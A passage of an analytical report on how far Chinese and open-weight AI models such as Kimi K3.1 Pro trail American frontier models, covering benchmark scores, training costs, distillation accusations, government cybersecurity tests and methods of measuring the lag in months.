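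MiMo-V2.6-Pro led the index's open-weight models for at most a month, until Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Nobody could download K3.1 Pro until 4 November, so Xiaomi's model remained the best downloadable one for up to twelve more days.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3 and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". Much of this post-training, which follows pretraining, was reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields. Moonshot therefore achieved the 11-point rise over K3 without pretraining a new model, in just over three months.

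Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth of 215 models at release, with 55 points (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Schock (2026) reports in *Aufholjagd: Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored three points higher and GPT-6 Astra scored lower than Kimi. An open-weight model had thus passed a leading American developer's flagship on a broad index that Kimi's developer did not run.

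Results are much less even across the individual tests. The table combines results from Moonshot and Artificial Analysis, as collected in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). All scores are percentages or points out of 100. Moonshot took some of its rivals' scores from other sources, so the rows from Moonshot are not controlled comparisons.

| Test | Source of scores | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
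|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon (long programming tasks) | Moonshot | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 (financial documents) | Moonshot | 64.4 | 62.2 | 54.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam (complex agent tasks) | Moonshot | 43.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | Moonshot | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| BenchCAD (rebuilding 3D objects) | Moonshot | 92.7 | 96.2 | 95.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | Moonshot | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |
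| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | Artificial Analysis | 73 | 70 | not given |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | Artificial Analysis | 31 | 26 | not given |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Artificial Analysis | 52 | 61 | not given |
| CritPt (physics) | Artificial Analysis | 25 | 32 | not given |

K3.1 Pro did best on programming and office work and worst on science. It trailed Astra by 30 points on Terminal-Bench Science in Moonshot's own comparison, so the gap is hard to attribute to a rival's choice of test. Artificial Analysis listed the benchmark as new, and developers had probably had little time to train on similar tasks. That might explain the gap, but K3.1 Pro may simply be weaker at science.

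The improvements over K3 follow a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis found that scores rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but only from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 23% to 25% on CritPt. Extra reinforcement learning seems to have improved the model's ability to carry out long tasks much more than its knowledge or its reasoning in physics. DeepSeek's R1 and V3.2 had a similar weakness.

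K3.1 Pro also ranked lower when ordinary users set the tasks. 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026) reports that it came first among open-weight models but 13th overall in Arena's ranking of agents, which covered more than 17,500 sessions. The 5 November ranking predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Anthropic and OpenAI released later that month.

After those releases, the gap to the leaders looked much larger. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives K3.1 Pro about 46 to 47 points on the Intelligence Index in early December, about 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. The article does not explain the drop from 55, but the most likely reason is another change of scale.

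| Date in 2026 | Open-weight model | Score | American model on the same scale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GLM-5.2 | 51 | Claude Fable 5, the leader: 60 | 9 |
| July | Kimi K3 | 57 | Claude Fable 5, the leader: 60 | 3 |
| September | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | Grok 4.7, not the leader: 46 | 0 |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 3 |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46–47 | The leading closed models | 11–12 |

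The gaps are more useful than the scores, though a point may represent a larger difference on one version than on another. They suggest that Moonshot came within a few points of the leading models in July and again in October, and that it held the October position for only a few weeks. It did not take first place either time.

### What government testers found

The joint British and American assessment of K3 in July tested a skill that Moonshot had not advertised, and K3 did much worse than its third place would suggest. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

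K3 reached the test's hardest milestone on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20. In a second test, a 32-step simulation of a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached 28.5. K3 completed it once in ten attempts, while the two best models did so six and seven times.

The agencies called these results preliminary and based K3's overall rating on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower those models' scores. That probably does not explain the gap, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

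K3.1 Pro did much better in December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that represented the closed frontier in June. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports the results on each network. On the easiest, K3.1 Pro completed three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 completed two. On the next, K3.1 Pro completed one of ten and Mythos 5 completed none, though their average progress was similar. Both failed all twelve attempts on the hardest.

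OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved that hardest network in every run they completed. Artificial Analysis had ranked K3.1 Pro above GPT-6 Astra in October, so a higher rank on its index did not mean equal ability at the hardest tasks. Because the index averages ten tests, a model that is good at most of them can rank above one that can do things no other model can.

Ten or twelve attempts are too few to rule out modest differences between K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5. The December tests also did not cover the skill that ExploitBench measures, so they do not show whether Moonshot had closed K3's widest gap. Moonshot had announced that it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). If the reduction worked, the results understate what Moonshot's training methods can achieve.

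K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. It had caught up with the June frontier but was still behind the October one.

### Low prices and training costs

These models vary too much in price to be called cheap as a group. MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost $0.13 per task on the Intelligence Index in September. K3 cost $0.94 in July, nearly as much as GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04, but about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of K3's output, compared with $4 for its predecessor K2.6, according to a second July report from Artificial Analysis (2026). Moonshot cut its prices by a third for K3.1 Pro, to half of what Anthropic charged for Opus 5.5. But K3.1 Pro produces very long outputs, and it cost $2.11 per task on the October version of the index.

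*Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) points out that open-weight AI loses money, so investors may be subsidizing users. These prices don't show how much training cost.

Xiaomi provides the firmest training figure. The reinforcement-learning stage of MiMo-V2.6-Pro took less than six days and cost about $2.62 million. The model generated around 750,000 answers, many of which involved long sequences of tool use. Generating and grading these answers accounted for over half the cost, and updating the model accounted for the rest. The figure excludes pretraining, earlier experiments and staff.

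That one stage cost about nine times what DeepSeek reported for all of R1's training after V3. Xiaomi still spends far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that Amodei expected leaders to put into reinforcement learning, but its spending is growing, as he predicted. Moonshot's larger post-training budget for K3.1 Pro also fits his prediction. Both companies improved their models by spending more as well as by finding cheaper methods.

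Moonshot estimates that K3's design, data and training recipes made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released a year earlier. Moonshot could have used that gain to train a model like K2 for 40% of the cost. Instead, although it is a follower, it reinvested the savings in a model with 2.8 times as many parameters, as Amodei says the leaders do.

Pretraining K3 cost an estimated $33 million if Moonshot used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, and paid as much per operation as DeepSeek did to pretrain V3. With K3's 104 billion active parameters, that many tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice as many as V4 Pro took. Half as many tokens would halve the cost, and newer chips or a less efficient cluster would also change it.

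### The claim that Chinese models cost a tenth as much

A common estimate is that Chinese developers train their models for about a tenth of what American developers spend. Whether this is true depends on which costs are compared.

The chip-hours used for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 differ by roughly this ratio, but the comparison covers only the final runs of two models from 2024, and Llama 3.1 was not particularly economical. For 2026, the $33 million estimate for K3 is a twelfth to a fifteenth of the $400 million to $500 million that a frontier run is thought to cost. The K3 estimate rests on an assumed amount of training text and leaves out reinforcement learning, and the American frontier figure is also uncertain.

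The ratios are different for total spending. By Denain and Wu's figures, Z.ai spent about one twenty-third as much as OpenAI on research compute, and MiniMax spent even less. These are company budgets, so they don't measure the efficiency of any one model, and they predate the models of 2026. A tenfold difference in cost also overstates the difference in efficiency if the cheaper model is weaker or arrives later, as Amodei argued about V3.

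### Money and chips

By 2026, these developers also had much more money than their reputation as cheap outsiders suggests. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July at a $35 billion valuation (ChinaTechNews.com, *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*, 2026; the title uses Singapore dollars). It had sought $1 billion to $2 billion. By August it was reportedly raising more at a $50 billion valuation (TechNode, *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation*, 2026). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was worth about $80 billion in June (Dina, *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*, 2026).

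These sums are large for a start-up but small by frontier standards. Moonshot's $3.5 billion would have covered about a month of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in the third quarter of 2026. The money arrived after K3 was finished, so K3 is better evidence than K3.1 Pro of what Moonshot could do with less money.

It is less clear which chips Moonshot used. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls cover. If he is right, K3's performance came partly from advanced hardware that Moonshot was not supposed to have, and a developer without such chips would find that performance harder to reproduce.

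After K3's launch, new users overwhelmed Moonshot's computers and the company suspended new subscriptions, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026). In late November, EconoTimes reported that American limits on computing could delay Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, into 2027 and stretch the interval between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. Such delays would mean that compute still limits how quickly these developers can release new models.

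With the same illustrative inputs as before, the theory section's lag formula suggests that a follower trailing by four and a half months should be spending roughly 40% as much as the leader. If Moonshot spent only a tenth as much, a further factor of about four remains unexplained. Moonshot may have developed better methods of its own, or it may have trained K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable, as Kratsios alleged.

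## How much cheap entrants learned from the leaders' models

If Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, then Anthropic paid for some of K3's development, and Moonshot's own spending understates the cost of building such a model from scratch. The same doubt applies to every cheap model near the frontier. Relying on a leader's outputs requires the leader to build a better model first, and a developer has less to learn from them as it catches up. A better algorithm would remain useful even after the developer had caught up.

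### What distillation saves

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model, because its owner does not give customers all those probabilities. Most people now use the word for training that needs only the stronger model's answers.

Entrants that learn from the leaders' models save mainly on data. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, points out that Western developers pay experts in mathematics, medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. A strong model produces similar material for much less money.

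Distillation also makes reinforcement learning easier to start, because worked examples can teach a model enough to solve a problem some of the time. But the model must then learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects. A follower still has to pretrain a model or download a pretrained one.

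### From imitation to reasoning

Researchers got discouraging early results in 2023 when they fine-tuned open-weight models such as Meta's LLaMA on answers from OpenAI's models. Stanford's Alpaca dataset had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that such training improved a model's style and its ability to follow instructions, but did much less for its factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Human raters still had trouble telling the imitations from the original. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by pretraining a powerful model, but that a rival with an equally good pretrained model could easily copy its behaviour.

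DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025 by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from its work on R1, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 4 billion tokens. That is 400 times as much text as was used to train Alpaca, and much of it showed the reasoning as well as the answer.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
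| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Training a model with 32 billion parameters on one pass through 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a four-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. With that much compute, the largest Qwen model reached 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% on GPQA Diamond. But Alibaba had already paid to pretrain Qwen, and DeepSeek had paid to build R1. The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH-500 but less than half on the other two tests, so a student model needs considerable capacity of its own.

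None of these students beat R1 on any of the three tests. Lambert says that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet did overtake its teacher, the larger Claude Opus, for a time, and he attributes this largely to distillation from versions of Opus inside the company. Distilled data can therefore contribute to a record-setting model if the developer adds enough training of its own, although Anthropic had also paid to develop the teacher.

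### How much of a compute gap it could close

Epoch AI tried to express results like these in terms of pretraining compute. On GPQA Diamond, distillation from R1 was equivalent to using several times the pretraining compute, and on the mathematics test it was equivalent to using several orders of magnitude more. Such a large difference between the two tests suggests that neither is a good guide to general ability.

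The gains are smaller in broader comparisons. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on the gain from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

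Based on this patchy evidence, as it describes it, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times" but does not close it. If Moonshot really spent a tenth as much as the leader, that would be enough to explain the remaining factor of about four in its short lag, but better methods could also explain it.

The lag formula is wrong for distillation because it treats every multiplier alike. A follower with a third of the leader's compute and a private algorithm worth a factor of four would move ahead. If the factor of four came instead from training on the leader's answers, it would shrink as the follower caught up.

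### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation when R1 came out. In February 2026, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all in breach of Anthropic's terms of service.

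Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the records. It said that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and let it trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is fairly specific evidence about who used Claude, but Anthropic did not estimate how much this use improved the three companies' models.

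Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts the combined total for MiniMax and Moonshot at 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible, though on the same assumption it comes to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the 4 billion used to train the Qwen models to reason. DeepSeek had less to gain because it already had a strong reasoning model, and it used some of the exchanges to grade answers.

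The White House took up the complaint in April, accusing China in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models' capabilities at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, as TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports.

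In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5 to make K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who replied that Fable 5 had been public for only about two weeks when K3 came out. Other researchers complained that officials had offered no evidence. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, agrees that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. The timing is a good answer to the charge about Fable 5, but it does not address Anthropic's accusation in February that Moonshot had used older Claude models.

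Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot AI's head of enterprise business, had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited the model's design instead. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked the release of K3's weights, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance.

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest accusation in a joint September advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the companies Anthropic had accused, and called distillation the core of all six companies' development strategy. They listed the American models each company had used, but some of the details cannot be right as written. For example, they said DeepSeek used GPT-5 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, in which case the claim does not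 help explain the low cost of the originals. They also repeated the claim that Moonshot used Fable 5 for K3.

The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. But at an illustrative $15 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $60,000. Even the 100 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected would cost $1.5 million, about 1% of what the company spent on research compute in nine months. Paying full price for every answer would therefore add little to a follower's costs. The large expense missing from its accounts is the development of the model that produced the answers.

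None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and accused the United States of a double standard, arguing that developers everywhere use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). With the second argument, the ministry defended the practice more than it denied it.

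At the end of September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. The earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July. That is probably too late to have helped K3 much, but early enough to have helped K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October after much further training.

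The accusers have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with these companies, and Anthropic uses the accusations in its post to argue for export controls.

### The case for engineering

Several analysts think the accusers exaggerate. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group says a chip shortage pushed Chinese developers to find ways for a model to relate each token to the others with an order of magnitude less computation. DeepSeek used such methods in V3.2 and V4 and published them, so the savings are certainly real. They are largest when a model processes long texts.

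Huang claimed that Moonshot's new optimiser let K3's developers get as much from 20 trillion tokens of training text as they would otherwise have got from 40 trillion, which would halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Experiments on other new optimisers have mostly found speedups of less than 1.5 times, so outsiders would need to test this one before relying on the figure.

Beren, who works at the AI developer Zyphra, argues that training on distilled answers only gives a model a start and that reinforcement learning produces the large gains, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. If American companies cut off all access to their models, Beren expects Chinese developers to hire experts to write examples instead. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts a temporary setback that would be worst for independent companies, which lack the data of a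 large technology group.

But Beren's own comparison suggests the setback could be expensive. The firms that supply expert-written data to Western developers earn billions of dollars. A company with MiniMax's budget could afford only a small part of that data, so distillation may save a follower much more on data than on compute.

Lambert thinks distillation contributes less to a finished model as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Distillation is also hard to do well, because the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and some teachers make a student worse. He expects it to help most when a follower enters a new field, such as the research physics in the CritPt benchmark. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by seven points on CritPt in October, so either Moonshot had not tried distillation in this field or it had not helped enough to close the gap.

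Both men have built models with distilled data, so they know the practice better than most commentators, but they would also lose something if it became illegal. They argue convincingly that a company that only copied answers could not have built K3, but less convincingly about how much longer K3 would have taken without the leaders' answers. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, with and without those answers, and neither side has offered such a comparison.

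### Papers, weights, staff and proof that it can be done

Followers learn from leaders' papers and released weights as well as from their models' outputs. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI published scaling laws in 2020. Later developers could use these results without repeating the experiments. Released weights save more work because a follower can skip pretraining, as DeepSeek did when it fine-tuned the Qwen models.

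Just knowing that something is possible sometimes helps others reproduce it. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won a competition in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on the competition's proteins, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train. The same thing happened with reasoning models after OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI has heard, but only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. It estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute, but calls its figure for o1 speculative.

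Copying still takes time. If a follower understood a new method on the day a leader released it but needed three months to train a model, the frontier's effective compute would grow 1.9-fold in that time, at the illustrative rate of twelvefold a year. Followers must also pay to find out which reported methods work.

Researchers who change jobs take methods with them, but higher pay tends to draw them to the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. American pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Some researchers do leave leading companies for poorer ones, such as France's Mistral AI, but nobody has measured how much they improve efficiency there.

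Economists have measured spillovers between companies in other industries. In one estimate that Epoch AI cites, a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. The effect is substantial, but it is an effect on market value, not model quality, and Epoch AI doubts that a spillover of this size could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

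Leaders can learn from followers too, especially from those that publish their methods and weights. The American developer Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the later stage of training its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

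## Measurements of how far followers trail

Followers that depend on a leader's answers, papers or weights will always trail by some amount of time. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 mostly range from two to ten months, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the lag.

### Turning scores into months

Researchers measure the lag by scoring all the models on one scale and finding how much earlier a leader's model first matched the best follower's score. Leaders release stronger models only every few months, so their scores rise in steps, and a difference of a couple of points can change the lag greatly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2026, according to scores Epoch AI published that May. That put it slightly above GPT-5, which scored 150 and was eight and a half months old, and slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and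 was five months old. K2.6's margin of error, 148 to 159, includes both scores.

Epoch AI refits the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts a follower as level with an older leading model if the follower scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. By this generous rule, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The average rises to six months if the follower's best-estimate score must be higher than the leader's.

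The measured lag also depends on the day researchers choose. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no stronger open-weight model had appeared in between. Suppose a follower releases a model every four months, and each is three months behind on its release day. The lag grows from three months to seven before the next release and averages five, so measuring only on release days would understate the average by two months.

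### General indices

In October 2025, Epoch AI drew one curve through the best open-weight models since 2023 and another through the best models of any kind, then measured the time between the curves at each score. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The 2026 estimate of four months uses a different method and covers only five months, so the difference between the two figures is not evidence that the lag grew.

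Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months. It counted two models as equal if their scores were within one point. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. The estimate used data to the end of 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3. Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

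Two measurements use Artificial Analysis' benchmarks and count from release day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) covers the 23 open-weight models that had beaten every earlier one. It reports a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Raschka used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time, and found lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, got a lag of 4.4 months from METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete.

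These methods can give very different estimates of the lag for the same model. V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but eight months behind in CAISI's evaluation, which included private tests.

### Why a small gap in points can be a long time

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Because the 2026 figure is given as a percentage and the 2023 figures are in percentage points, they do not show how much the gap shrank.

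The lag in time also depends on how fast the leaders' scores are rising, so neither figure gives it. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed by an average of eight points. That is about 5% of GPT-5.5's score of 158, but nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI reports a shorter lag of four months for the same period, mostly because its rule for ties is generous.

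Stanford's report concludes that the gap has "effectively closed" and that the two countries' models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today (2026). The State of AI Report says Chinese models had reached the top five of LMArena's overall ranking by mid-2026, but none had taken and held first place. A brief tie, like R1's in early 2025, could explain both descriptions.

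A follower can also have a short lag and still be far behind the best model of the day. In mid-June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old, but it was nine points behind Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released about a week earlier. The lag would have been 3.4 months even if Fable 5 had not existed. Researchers could measure how long Fable 5's lead lasted only after an open-weight model caught up. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by 4 November, so catching up took at most five months.

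Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November, above the earlier trend. When the leaders improve faster, a follower that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in points.

### Cybersecurity

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest series of measurements for a single skill, cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, uses two kinds of test. The first gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best models released four months before it. The second test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far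 as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer network tests. It also warned that followers might not repeat the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. K3.1 Pro tied with Claude Mythos 5 in December, about four and a half months after Mythos 5 was released, so at least one follower appears to have repeated them.

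Epoch AI's cybersecurity index gives a somewhat longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, names Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model in October 2026. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. According to a summary on the website 4o4-ai, another study used tasks that security professionals had timed and found that the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

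These figures are fairly close, given how much the tests differ. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, but published no lag in months with that verdict.

### Public and private tests

A 2026 analysis covered nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download, and eight private ones, whose owners keep the questions secret. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. About 110 such intervals gave a current lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

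Training towards known tests could produce this difference. Suppose the leaders' score on a public exam rises by five points a month and a follower is really eight months, or 40 points, behind. If the follower practises on similar questions and gains 20 points on that exam alone, it will appear only four months behind. Leaders also train for benchmarks, so the apparent lag shrinks only if followers do it more. The analysis suggests that they do, because large American companies have more business customers to learn from and depend less on published scores. A developer can also get this effect by accident if benchmark questions remain in its training text.

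Developers also choose which results to publish. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's launch figures, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Yet Moonshot itself placed K3 behind Sol overall.

The private tests also have faults, several of which lengthen the measured lag. Testers often run Chinese models on other firms' computers to keep their questions from Chinese companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private collection of hard mathematics problems, which may have raised its scores. All three benchmarks that the analysis classed as reasoning were private, so the longer lag on private tests may reflect followers' weaker reasoning. Few benchmarks test every model, so the researchers had to judge which intervals to accept. They left most of those judgements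 to Claude Opus 4.7 and overruled some.

Other evidence still points towards a longer lag on unfamiliar work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a benchmark Epoch AI built from photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and building data tools. Mantell and Stewart write that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks, while the open-weight ones struggled even with those. For an institution that wants a model for practical work, the private figure of 8 to 10 months is probably the safer assumption.

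### Open-weight, Chinese and cheap

None of these measurements groups developers by how much they spend. "Open-weight" describes only how a company distributes a model. Epoch AI found that the lag briefly disappeared in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored about as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Epoch AI estimates that Meta, the follower, used more compute to train Llama (3.8 × 10²⁵ operations) than Anthropic, the leader, used to train Sonnet (2.7 × 10²⁵).

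A rich company can also trail by a long way. Amazon, one of the largest spenders on data centres, published the weights of Ergo on 1 December. Ergo was the best American open-weight model, but Raschka puts it 175 days behind, nearly three times as far behind as K3.1 Pro was at its release. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, and it scored nine points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Because OpenAI built both models, the gap reflects what it chose to give away.

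Not all Chinese models are open-weight. Alibaba, for example, sold access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights. The average lag for Chinese models, seven months, is longer than the average for open-weight models partly because it excludes Meta's models, which led the open-weight group at times in 2023 and 2024.

The best evidence on how little compute followers need comes from comparing the training compute of individual models. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 and, speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. K2.5 came out five and a half months later, scored 1.8 points lower and used about an eleventh of the compute. If shared methods become four times as efficient each year, they account for a factor of 1.9 over that time. The lower score accounts for another factor of 1.3, assuming each point takes 17% more effective compute. That leaves a factor of about 4.5 unexplained,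 or about three if methods improve tenfold a year. An overestimate of GPT-5's compute could account for some or all of the remainder.

### Models that leaders have not released

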